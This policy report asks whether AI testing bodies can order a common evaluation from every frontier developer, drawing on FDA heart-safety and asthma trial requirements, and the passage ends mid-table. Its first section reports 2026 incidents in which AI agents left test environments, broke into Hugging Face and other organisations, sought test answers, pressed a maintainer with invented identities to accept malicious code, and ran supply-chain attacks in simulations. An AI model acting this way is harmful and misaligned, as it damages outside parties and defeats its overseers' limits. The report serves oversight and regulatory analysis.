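# Legal powers of AI testing bodies to require an evaluation from every frontier developer

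## The question, and the incidents of 2026 that raise it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A few companies build such models, and they run evaluations on each one before releasing it. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Some resemble written exams. In others, the model works as an agent, acting on its own over many steps, running commands and reading the results, until it finishes the task or gives up. In a common cybersecurity evaluation, an agent has to find a piece of data hidden in a mock computer network.

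Developers choose most of these tests themselves. That works less well once there is a cross-developer signal, meaning evidence of the same risk in models from two or more developers, because each company will have measured the risk in its own way or not at all. To get comparable answers, a government needs a class-wide requirement, which is a legal duty on every maker of a kind of product to run the same test. Drug regulators already impose such duties. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made the developers of new diabetes drugs, and the makers of a family of asthma drugs, run large and costly safety trials. In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI models had broken into outsiders' computer systems, and it became a practical question whether any public body could impose a similar duty on AI developers.

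### Three public bodies

Britain and the United States have built bodies that test frontier AI models to find out what the models do. The European Union has built a regulator, which can make companies act and penalise them if they do not.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation in the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By its own account, it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it tests leading models before and after release. Its access to those models depends on voluntary agreements, according to Shepparton News, so no law requires a developer to enter one.

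In May 2026, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. These built on 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (Pan, *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*).

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Office has held enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 and has already sent developers formal requests for information relevant to the summer's incidents.

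### What happened in 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, the agents had escaped an environment meant to cut them off from the internet, then entered Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Its paper *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. The agents were looking for answers to test problems they could not solve, and they worked together although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on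 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reported that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The circumstances differed from OpenAI's. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the exercises. The instructions said that Claude had no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, so Claude had no barrier to break through. Anthropic concluded at the time that this was closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models.

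In September, Anthropic retracted much of that. It reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It also found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had shown a reckless willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. When researchers replayed the run of one model, Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that its surroundings were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The revision matters for a class-wide requirement because a testing firm can fix a badly configured network once, but a disposition like this is something to look for in every developer's models.

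AISI found an incident in its own testing. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system and traced it to agents that had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to see the most the models could do, so this incident was not an escape either.

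Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. AISI recorded no such action from the other five models, which shared the remaining 44 runs. These figures do not reliably rank the models, because the runs were not independent (some later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left behind) and set-up errors made some tasks look impossible to solve by permitted means.

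Several of the published accounts overlap, so it is easy to count one event twice. The investigation by METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, covers the same Hugging Face break-in as OpenAI's report. Mythos 5 was involved in two separate events, one in Anthropic's exercises with Irregular and one in AISI's test. Anthropic's September assessment does not include the AISI event. Another post by OpenAI describes AISI's test and a different incident, in which OpenAI models broke into a real website during an exercise run by Irregular. Both became public on 4 August, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported.

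Meta said in early August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside company's service, again after Irregular had left internet access open by mistake, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. This also happened during an Irregular exercise, and Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Reuters' *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* reports that a research firm, Frontier Security, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment designed by AISI and had reached information beyond it. This case is weaker evidence because the report mentions no break-in at another organisation.

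ComplexDiscovery warns against treating the OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot cases as one escape repeated four times, since they involved different failures. Anthropic's incidents, Meta's, Google's and one of OpenAI's also all involved the same testing firm, Irregular, so counting developers overstates the number of independent observations. But the open connection explains only how the models could reach real systems, not why some of them continued after seeing signs that the systems were real. The Hugging Face break-in and AISI's findings did not involve Irregular, and they are enough to establish a cross-developer signal for at least OpenAI and Anthropic.

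Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would take unsanctioned action during a cyber evaluation, this time in a fully simulated environment where it could not harm anyone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, reports that Astra took such action more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.) Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, gives Astra's rate as 29.2% of simulations.

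Anthropic had meanwhile built its own simulation, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved in such ways about 30% of the time. That rate can't be compared with GPT-6 Astra's 29.2%, because the scenarios and the people scoring them were different. Comparing the companies' models would require a common test, and even that would leave doubt about how the models would behave outside a simulation. Anthropic raises this doubt about its own results because its newer models did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

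### Asking, demanding, testing, ordering

A public body that wants such a comparison can have any of four levels of power. It may only be able to ask, in which case developers can decline. It may be able to require developers to hand over what they know. It may have a power to test, which is legal authority to obtain a model and evaluate it itself. Or it may have a power to order a test, which is legal authority to make the developer run a test the body specifies.

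A power to demand information covers only what already exists, so it differs from a power to order a test. A developer that never looked for unauthorised actions by its agents can truthfully answer that it has no results.

The power to test differs from the power to order a test, first in who pays. People conflate the two because both produce new evidence. A body that does its own testing must pay for staff, computing and secure facilities, and its costs grow with every developer and every new model. It also carries the risk of the testing, as AISI learned in July when the agents it was testing targeted real people. Under an order, each developer pays for its own test, so ordering tests from seven developers costs the public body little more than ordering one, apart from the work of checking what they submit.

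A body that runs its own test has more control over the method than one that orders a test. AISI decided whether its agents had internet access, had the developers' filters turned off, and could stop everything within an hour if something looked wrong. A body that orders a test has to set out the method in writing beforehand and then trust someone else to follow it. Small differences in method can change the result. For instance, AISI has shown that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes the capability that an evaluation measures. If an order didn't set that limit, two developers could comply fully and still report figures that aren't comparable.

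A testing body that runs a test itself has the transcripts (step-by-step records of what each agent did) and can go back to them when a new suspicion arises. If it orders a test instead, it gets a report, and the company keeps the transcripts unless the order covers them too. Events in the summer showed why this matters. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked for six days on OpenAI's premises to form an independent view of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI could redact what they published, although METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. At Anthropic, the January incident came to light only because staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR, which shows that even a company searching in good faith can miss what is in its own files.

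### One requirement, four questions

To compare legal systems, suppose a government wants to require each frontier developer to run one named test for unauthorised actions by AI agents against outside systems, and to report the result.

The requirement would have to reach OpenAI and Anthropic, where the signal arose, and also Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and a Chinese developer such as Moonshot that releases open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters. None of the incidents above involved xAI or Mistral, but the lack of a reported incident is weak evidence that none occurred. Google's break-ins happened in May and became public in September. Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January, which the company also did not report until September. A requirement that covered only companies with a known incident would also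 reward those that had not looked for one.

Moonshot is on the list because its case clearly shows the difference between the power to test a model and the power to make its developer test it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a public body can test the model without anyone's permission, and AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3's cyber capabilities in the summer of 2026. They would need the second power to make Moonshot, a company in China, run a test and report the result.

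Whether a given law could carry the sample requirement depends on the answers to four questions.

1. What may set the requirement off? A law might demand proof of harm, or a serious incident, or no more than a reasonable suspicion. Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from tests rather than from ordinary use, and the GPT-6 Astra result comes from a simulation in which nothing real happened.
2. Whom can it bind? The law may stop at the border, or cover only models that are on the market, or only the developer whose own model misbehaved. The model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was for internal use only.
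3. May the body name the test? A general duty to assess risks leaves the choice of method to each company, and could produce seven tests that cannot be compared.
4. What happens if a developer refuses? The consequence might be a fine or a ban on sales. Where access rests on a voluntary agreement, there may be no legal consequence at all.

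## Diabetes drugs: a heart-safety test required before approval

For decades the FDA approved drugs for type 2 diabetes because they lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Lowering HbA1c protects the small blood vessels of the eyes and kidneys, but it is a poor guide to heart attacks and strokes, which cause most deaths among people with the disease. The approval trials were fairly short, enrolled patients at low risk of heart trouble, and relied on whatever the doctors running them chose to report, according to a background paper the FDA (2018) wrote for its outside advisers. A drug could therefore control blood sugar well and damage the heart without its maker noticing.

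### Two companies' drugs come under suspicion

The first warning concerned muraglitazar, a Bristol-Myers Squibb drug that had not yet reached the market. In September 2005 an FDA advisory committee, a panel of outside experts whose votes the agency weighs but need not follow, recommended approving it. *Study raises alarm about potential new diabetes drug's safety* (2005) reported that in October researchers at the Cleveland Clinic published an analysis of the documents the panel had considered and urged the FDA to refuse approval. Of 2,374 patients on muraglitazar, 35 had died or had a heart attack or stroke (1.47%), compared with 9 of 1,351 in the comparison groups (0.67%). The FDA asked the company for more data on the drug's effects on the heart, and the company withdrew its application.

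Rosiglitazone was a bigger problem because people were already taking it. GlaxoSmithKline had sold it as Avandia since 1999. *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate trials. Nissen and Wolski screened 116 trials and found 48 with a randomised comparison group and more than 24 weeks of treatment. They excluded six that recorded no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths, because their method could not use such trials, and analysed the other 42.

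Patients on rosiglitazone had 43% higher odds of a heart attack (odds ratio 1.43, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98) and 64% higher odds of dying from cardiovascular causes (odds ratio 1.64, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 2.74). Because these events were rare, the odds ratios are almost the same as ratios of risks. The interval for deaths includes 1, which means no difference, so chance could plausibly explain that result.

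In the raw totals, heart attacks were slightly less common among patients on rosiglitazone (86 among 15,560 patients, or 0.55%) than among the others (72 among 12,283, or 0.59%). The increase appears only after comparing patients within each trial and then combining the results. This method is sounder because the trials enrolled different kinds of patients and some had far more people in one group than the other. But it also made the result depend on statistical choices, and critics soon tried different ones.

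Diamond and colleagues, whose critique appears in HealthDay's *Researchers Fault Recent Meta-Analysis on Rosiglitazone*, got lower odds ratios that were not statistically significant. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009) showed in *Rosiglitazone* that different reasonable methods could strengthen or weaken the finding. When they kept only comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the only difference between the groups, both risk estimates rose, and the increase in cardiovascular deaths became significant. When they instead included the eligible trials with no events, neither increase was significant. Nissen and Wolski had warned that reclassifying a few events could change their odds ratios, and that they had worked from published summaries because they had no access to patient records.

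Later evidence did not settle whether rosiglitazone raises the risk of heart attacks. GlaxoSmithKline's trial, RECORD, followed 4,447 patients for an average of 5.5 years. According to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*, the trial found no overall increase in cardiovascular hospitalisation or death, but recorded too few heart attacks for firm conclusions about them. Wallach, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, eventually obtained patient records from 33 trials. They found a clear increase in heart failure (odds ratio 1.54) and a smaller, uncertain increase in heart attacks (odds ratio 1.17, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.51). In 26 of the 29 trials they checked, the patient records contained more heart attacks than the company summaries that earlier analyses had used.

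### From two drugs to every new one

The FDA acted before the question about rosiglitazone was settled. It could have limited the requirement to drugs that act on a group of cell receptors called PPARs, as muraglitazar and rosiglitazone both do, but even closely related drugs seemed to differ in their effects on the heart. Pioglitazone, from the same family as rosiglitazone, had shown a trend towards fewer cardiovascular events in a large trial.

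Treatments unrelated to PPARs had also caused scares. In 1970 a study reported that patients on an older drug, tolbutamide, died of cardiovascular causes about two and a half times as often as patients treated with diet alone. In 2008 a trial called ACCORD compared intensive lowering of blood sugar with standard treatment, and 257 patients died in the intensive group, compared with 203 in the standard group. If lowering blood sugar more intensively could be associated with more deaths, part of the problem was the approval standard, which applied to every diabetes drug.

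In July 2008 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether a diabetes drug should need a long-term cardiovascular trial even if its own trials had shown no worrying signal. It told members to assume that a drug with such a signal would need one. Chong and colleagues at the agency later reproduced the question in *Introductory Remarks* (2018). The committee voted 14–2 in favour, according to FDAnews' *Diabetes Drugs Must Undergo Cardiac Safety Studies, Advisory Committee Says*. Members thought such a trial would have to last five years and could still be running when the drug went on sale.

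Even a company with clean results would have to run a costly trial because of what had happened with other companies' products, which makes this a class-wide requirement in the sense that matters for AI.

### What the guidance asked for

The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), published that December, turned the vote into instructions for any company developing a new drug for type 2 diabetes.

1. The company sets up an independent committee to decide which events count as heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths. Its members do not know which patients received the drug.
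2. The trials include people at higher risk, such as older patients and those with advanced diabetes or impaired kidneys. They will probably need to run longer than the usual three to six months, for example at least two years.
3. Before applying for approval, the company pools its trials and calculates the ratio of cardiovascular risk on the drug to the risk without it. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval should be below 1.8. If the pooled data cannot show that, the company runs an additional large safety trial.
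4. If the upper end falls between 1.3 and 1.8, and the drug otherwise merits approval, the company can sell it but generally has to run a further trial to bring the upper end below 1.3. If the upper end is already below 1.3, it generally need not.

Meeting the limit was not enough if the central estimate was too high. The FDA said, for example, that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of the range was below 1.8.

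The guidance set the outcome to measure and the limit to meet, but left the detailed trial design to each company. An equivalent for AI agents would define an unauthorised action and set a maximum rate, while letting each developer build its own test environment. That would fall short of the sample requirement, and the diabetes trials later showed the drawback of letting each company design its own trial.

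The guidance also covered only new drugs, so it did not apply to rosiglitazone, the drug that had done most to prompt it. The FDA promised separate advice for drugs already on sale.

### Where 122 and 611 come from

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if a trial were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. Half of the other 5% would be too low and half too high. A drug whose true risk ratio is exactly 1.8 therefore has only a 2.5% chance of producing an interval that ends below 1.8, which protects patients. The company worries instead that a harmless drug will fail because too small a trial made the interval too wide.

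The width of the interval depends more on the number of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths than on the number of people enrolled. Statisticians work with the natural logarithm (ln) of the ratio because errors on that scale are roughly symmetrical. In a trial with two equal arms and E total events split about evenly between them, the standard error of the log ratio is about 2 ÷ √E. The upper end of the interval lies 1.96 standard errors above the estimated log ratio.

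Suppose the drug has no effect on the heart. The true ratio is then 1, and its logarithm is 0, but luck will push the estimate up or down. To have 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of passing, the company must allow for an estimate that comes out 1.28 standard errors too high. Both allowances have to fit below the logarithm of the limit:

(1.96 + 1.28) × 2 ÷ √E = ln(limit)

Solving for the number of events gives:

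E = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln limit)²

The numerator is 41.99. For a limit of 1.8, the logarithm is 0.588 and its square is 0.3455, so E is 121.5, which rounds up to 122 events. For a limit of 1.3, the logarithm is 0.262 and its square is 0.0688, so E is just over 610, which rounds up to 611. Chong and colleagues presented the same counts and calculated how much observation would be needed to reach them if 3% of patients had an event each year.

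| Upper limit to rule out | Events needed | Patient-years needed | Highest estimate that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 4,067 | 1.26 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 8,533 | 1.17 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 20,367 | 1.11 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 154,233 | 1.04 |

A patient-year is one person followed for one year, so meeting the 1.3 limit requires following roughly 10,000 people for two years. The two-stage rule let companies start selling a drug after the smaller test. Applying the 1.3 limit before approval would have kept each drug off the market until its trials had recorded five times as many events.

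Saxagliptin, which the FDA was already reviewing when the guidance came out, shows why the larger number of events matters. Its original trials recorded only 40 relevant events. Patients on the drug had about half the risk of the comparison group, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.0, well below 1.8. The apparent benefit disappeared when the drug's makers later ran a trial that recorded 1,222 events.

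### A recommendation with a refusal behind it

Formally, companies did not have to follow the guidance. Every page is labelled "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations", and the text explains that "should" means suggested, not required. A company could propose another approach if it satisfied the law.

The pressure came from section 355 of title 21 of the US Code, which bars companies from putting a new drug on the interstate market without FDA approval. Under subsection (d), the agency must refuse approval if the company has not carried out adequate safety tests by all reasonably applicable methods, if the results fail to show that the drug is safe, or if the agency has too little information to decide. The company may ask for a hearing, but the FDA does not have to prove that the drug causes heart attacks, because missing evidence of safety is sufficient grounds for refusal.

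So companies knew in advance what evidence the FDA would regard as adequate. A company that ignored the guidance risked refusal after years of spending on development. It could argue for a different method, but it could not sell the drug while it argued. This leverage depends on pre-market approval, a rule that a company may not sell a product until a regulator has accepted the evidence for it. Companies incorporated abroad need the same approval to sell in the United States.

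Companies and commentators soon treated the limits as mandatory. A review of one of the drugs, *Saxagliptin for the treatment of type 2 diabetes mellitus*, states that results "must" meet the 1.8 limit for the FDA to consider approval, although the guidance had used "should". In the trade press, Pink Sheet's *Type 2 Diabetes Developers Take Heart* called the limit a new "safety bar" and told developers they could clear it. Some companies started the large trial before approval to have enough events. The application for canagliflozin included 201 events, 161 of them from an early look at an outcome trial that was still running. The estimated ratio was 0.91, and the upper end of its confidence interval was 1.22.

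The FDA had a separate statutory power to impose a postmarketing requirement, a study or trial that a company must run on an approved drug. In its standard wording for these requirements, the FDA cited signals of serious cardiovascular risk with "some medications" for type 2 diabetes and said that existing data had not definitively ruled out the same risk for the drug in question. It could therefore impose the requirement without a bad result from that company.

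### What the trials found

Between issuing the guidance and October 2018, the FDA approved 13 new non-insulin diabetes drugs. By then, eight drugs had completed a cardiovascular outcome trial under the guidance. None of the eight trials found an increase in the main measure, which combined several outcomes, usually heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death, and some found a reduction. The table gives the published hazard ratios from four trials. A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in two groups and can be read much like a risk ratio.

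| Trial | Drug | Patients | Events | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVOR-TIMI 53 | saxagliptin | 16,492 | 1,222 | 1.00 (0.89–1.12) |
| EMPA-REG OUTCOME | empagliflozin | 7,020 | 772 | 0.86 (0.74–0.99) |
| LEADER | liraglutide | 9,340 | 1,302 | 0.87 (0.78–0.97) |
| SUSTAIN-6 | semaglutide | 3,297 | 254 | 0.74 (0.58–0.95) |

All four intervals end well below 1.3, including the one from SUSTAIN-6, which the drug's maker had designed only for the 1.8 limit, with a minimum of 122 events.

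The table does not show which drug is best for the heart. According to the FDA's background paper, the trials looked alike but enrolled patients at different levels of risk and followed them for different lengths of time. LEADER, for example, gave patients about a year and a half more exposure and follow-up than ELIXA, which found no benefit from a related drug. The agency could not tell whether the gap in results came from the drugs, the trials or chance. The FDA could use the shared limit to judge whether each drug passed, but the limit did not make the trials' measurements comparable. A government that wants to compare AI models would have to specify more of the test than the FDA did.

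The trials also revealed harms that were not listed in the rule. In SAVOR-TIMI 53, more patients on saxagliptin went into hospital with heart failure. In EXAMINE, a shorter trial of a similar drug, the increase was about the same size but not statistically significant. In the canagliflozin trials, amputations were more common among patients taking the drug.

### Cost, benefit and the 2020 draft

Critics of the rule could point out that none of the trials had found the harm it was meant to look for. The trials were also "large, expensive", as AJMC's *Deeper Dive Into Rosiglitazone Data Reveals Link to CV Risk* put it. The cardiologist William Hiatt objected to the rule's principle when the FDA proposed extending it to weight-loss drugs. Pink Sheet's *The Inevitable Outcome* reported that he did not think a drug with no sign of cardiovascular risk should automatically face such a trial.

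The clean record could mean that the new drugs were all safe for the heart, or that the prospect of the trial led companies to abandon risky drugs early. The results of completed trials are consistent with both explanations.

The rule's benefits gave its defenders a better argument. It gave companies much more reason to run trials large enough to reveal drugs that protect the heart, though nobody had designed it for that purpose. When the advisory committee revisited the rule in October 2018, members called its effect "incredibly impactful", according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019). Such findings are now commercially valuable too. In August 2026, after a trial with 13,299 participants, the FDA allowed Eli Lilly to claim that Mounjaro reduces cardiovascular risk (Smith, *FDA Approves Mounjaro to Reduce Cardiovascular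 Risk in Type 2 Diabetes*, 2026). Still, these benefits are a stronger argument for large trials than for forcing every company to run one for safety reasons.

The committee voted 10–9 that all new diabetes drugs should still have to rule out an unacceptable cardiovascular risk, with or without a signal. Some of those who voted no objected specifically to covering drugs without a signal. Most members wanted to drop the two-stage limits, and many liked the idea of a single limit before approval, such as 1.5, which would require about 256 events. Most also thought that one drug's result should not stand in for others of its type, because nobody knew how the drugs affected the heart.

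The FDA sided with the minority on the central question. The FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), a draft guidance issued in March of that year, withdrew the 2008 document and dropped the uniform limits. It cited advice to base later trials on signals from each drug's own development "rather than a one-size-fits-all approach". In place of a risk limit it proposed minimum amounts of evidence:

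- at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug in the final stage of trials before approval;
- at least 1,500 patients treated for a year or more, and 500 for two years or more;
- at least 600 patients with established cardiovascular disease, 600 over the age of 65, and 500 with moderate to severe kidney disease.

In May 2026 the FDA's website still marked the document as a draft and "Not for implementation", six years after the agency withdrew the earlier guidance. The FDA can still refuse approval, and under the draft, the makers of some drugs may still have to collect enough events to rule out a particular risk.

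Large heart-safety trials have also continued. Halpern (October 2026), in *Orforglipron Shows CV Safety vs Insulin Glargine in ACHIEVE-4*, reported on a trial of Eli Lilly's diabetes pill in 2,749 people at high cardiovascular risk. The hazard ratio was 0.84, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 1.20. The width of that interval implies about 122 events, the number that the withdrawn 1.8 limit would have required.

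## Asthma drugs: trials ordered after approval

The diabetes rule worked because companies needed the FDA's permission before they could sell a new drug. Makers of long-acting beta-agonists, a class of asthma drugs, already had that permission, and some had been selling their products since the 1990s. The FDA required new trials from them under a power that Congress had created in 2007 for drugs already on the market. A government worried about AI models already in use would need a similar power.

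### A danger that seemed to depend on a second drug

Long-acting beta-agonists (LABAs) keep the muscles around the airways relaxed. Inhaled corticosteroids, which many patients also take, reduce inflammation in the lungs. The dispute centred on two LABAs, salmeterol and formoterol. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold salmeterol as Serevent and, combined with a steroid, as Advair. AstraZeneca, Merck and Novartis sold products containing formoterol.

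*Beta-Adrenergic Agonists* reports that in an early British study of more than 25,000 patients, the risk of dying from asthma was about three times as high on salmeterol as on salbutamol, a shorter-acting drug, though chance could explain the difference. In the Salmeterol Multicenter Asthma Research Trial (SMART), GSK added either salmeterol or a placebo to patients' usual treatment. The company stopped the trial in 2003 after an interim analysis showed a fourfold increase in deaths on salmeterol, according to *Long-acting beta-agonists plus inhaled corticosteroids safety*.

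According to *Prescribing of long-acting beta-2-agonists/inhaled corticosteroids after the SMART trial*, GSK had also struggled to recruit patients. The increase in a broader measure, respiratory deaths and life-threatening events combined, was statistically significant among African American patients but not overall. African American patients with no prescription for an inhaled steroid at the start had 5.6 times the risk on salmeterol (confidence interval 1.2 to 25.3), while those with a prescription showed no significant difference.

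The steroid may therefore have removed the danger, but SMART could not establish that because, as Busse, Bateman and colleagues (2018) point out, the trial neither required patients to keep taking steroids nor supervised whether they did. The FDA pooled other trials and found no increase in serious asthma events among patients who received both drugs as part of the trial, but the numbers were too small for a firm answer. Other researchers' pooled analyses contradicted one another. A reanalysis of three formoterol trials had raised similar concerns about that drug, so GSK was no longer the only company whose drug was in question.

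In 2010 the FDA required new labels warning against using LABAs without a steroid. GSK announced that June that it had received a letter directing it to change the labels of Serevent and Advair. The new wording was meant for the whole class of drugs, but the letter covered only GSK's products. It was still unclear whether LABAs were safe when taken with a steroid.

### The power Congress added in 2007

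Before 2007, the FDA could order trials of an approved drug only in a few situations, for example when it had approved the drug before anyone had confirmed its clinical benefit, or had postponed testing in children. Otherwise it had to negotiate a commitment with the company. Congress changed this by adding section 505(o)(3) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 355(o)(3)). The provision took effect on 25 March 2008, according to the FDA's *Postmarketing requirements and commitments legislative background*.

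The law permits an order for three reasons. The FDA may want to:

- learn more about a serious risk that it already knows the drug carries;
- follow up a signal that the drug may carry such a risk;
- look for a serious risk that nobody expected but that existing data suggest is possible.

Serious risks include death, admission to hospital and lasting disability. Under the U.S. Code, a signal of such a risk can come from a clinical trial, reports of side effects, published research or other scientific data that the FDA considers appropriate. The agency therefore does not have to prove that a drug has harmed anyone before ordering a trial.

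The FDA must base the order on scientific data, "including information regarding chemically-related or pharmacologically-related drugs". This wording makes a class-wide requirement possible, because the agency can cite trouble with one company's product when it orders a trial from another. The FDA's guidance on using the power, *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2011), also interprets the statutory definitions to include a "class effect", meaning a risk that does not appear to be confined to one member of a class. If its statute had equivalent wording, an AI regulator could cite OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in an order to Google or xAI. The regulator would first have to decide what makes two models related. For drugs, this can usually be decided from their chemistry and how they act on the body.

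The FDA can attach a requirement to a new drug when it approves the drug. Once the drug is on sale, the agency can add a requirement only if it becomes aware of new safety information. This can include a new analysis of old data or better evidence about how often a known side effect occurs.

The law also requires the agency to consider less burdensome methods first. Before ordering a study, it has to find that side-effect reports and its own system for analysing electronic health records will not be sufficient. Before ordering a clinical trial, it has to find that a study will not be sufficient either. In a trial, the investigators decide who gets the drug, while a study may simply compare the records of patients whose doctors have already decided.

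That difference was important for the asthma drugs. Doctors tend to prescribe an additional drug to patients whose asthma is harder to control, and those patients are more likely to end up in hospital whatever they take, so comparing records could easily confuse the drug's effect with the severity of the disease. In 2010 an FDA advisory committee voted that randomised trials would best answer the question, according to BioCentury's *FDA requiring LABA safety trials* (2011). An AI law built the same way would make the regulator explain why incident reports and developers' existing results were not enough before it could order a new test.

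The statute is less explicit about who designs the trial. It authorises the FDA to require one, and in its 2011 guidance the agency said it believed this included authority to describe how the company must conduct the trial and in which patients. *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2019), the FDA's draft revision, omits that qualification and presents describing the trial as part of the agency's normal procedure. The reason for specifying the design is that a company free to choose its own could satisfy the order with a trial too small to find the harm.

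An order binds the company that holds the drug's approval or has applied for one, which the statute calls a "responsible person". The power does not cover generic or non-prescription drugs. The section does not mention orders addressed to a class of drugs, so to cover a class, the FDA has to impose a requirement on each company for its own drug. Officials senior enough to approve a drug have to make each decision.

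### Five trials with a common design

The FDA (2011) announced on 15 April that it was requiring the manufacturers of LABAs to conduct five trials. (Busse and colleagues date the requirement itself to 2010.) Four trials would each enrol 11,700 adults and adolescents and test one drug: AstraZeneca's Symbicort, GSK's Advair Diskus, Merck's Dulera or Novartis's Foradil. The fifth, also of Advair Diskus, would enrol 6,200 children aged 4 to 11, bringing the total to 53,000 patients.

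Every trial tested whether adding a LABA to an inhaled steroid caused more serious asthma events than the steroid alone. Patients took their assigned treatment for six months, and neither they nor their doctors knew which it was. The main measure was the number of asthma-related deaths, hospital admissions and intubations, in which doctors insert a breathing tube.

Each adult trial had to be large enough to have a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling of the risk if the LABA in fact did no harm. The formula behind the diabetes limits gives the number of events this takes:

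4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln 2)² = 87.4, or 88 events

If 0.75% of patients have a serious event within six months, a trial needs about 11,700 patients to reach 88 events. The children's trial had a looser limit, a ratio of 2.7, so it needed only 43 events and about half as many patients.

Even trials of this size could not measure the effect on deaths and intubations separately, because both are so rare. The companies worked with the FDA to harmonise their methods so that an independent committee could combine the results of the four adult trials. Lim's *Update on the Safety of Long Acting Beta Agonists (LABA)* describes three committees that the trials shared. One oversaw the trials, another monitored the data as they came in, and a third decided which events were related to asthma, without knowing who had received which treatment. The analysts planned to withhold the combined result if they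 found that the companies' results differed too much.

This went well beyond the diabetes guidance, which had left trial design to the companies, and it comes close to the sample requirement for AI. The companies used shared methods but enrolled different mixes of patients. Black patients, a particular concern after SMART, made up about 15% of GSK's adult trial, compared with about 7% of AstraZeneca's and 6% of Merck's, so roughly half of the black patients in the combined analysis came from GSK's trial.

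Each company's legal duty remained separate. According to Lim, the FDA required each sponsor of a long-acting beta-agonist (LABA) approved for asthma to run a trial. Each company tested its own LABA against a steroid it chose and submitted its own report. Novartis had to supply two inhalers because its LABA, Foradil, contained no steroid.

Novartis withdrew Foradil from the US market. It ended its trial on 15 October 2015, for reasons unrelated to safety, with only 823 patients enrolled. The other three companies were running separate trials and continued them. A duty that comes with the right to sell a product lasts only as long as the company wants to sell it, so an AI developer could escape a similar order by withdrawing its model.

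### What 41,297 patients showed

On 20 December, the FDA (2017) reported the results of its review of the four completed trials, which included 41,297 patients in total. The table gives the number of patients who had a serious asthma event.

| Trial | With LABA and steroid | With steroid alone | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advair, adults and adolescents | 34 | 33 | 1.03 (0.64–1.66) | 2.0 |
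| Symbicort | 43 | 40 | 1.07 (0.70–1.65) | 2.0 |
| Dulera | 39 | 32 | 1.22 (0.76–1.94) | 2.0 |
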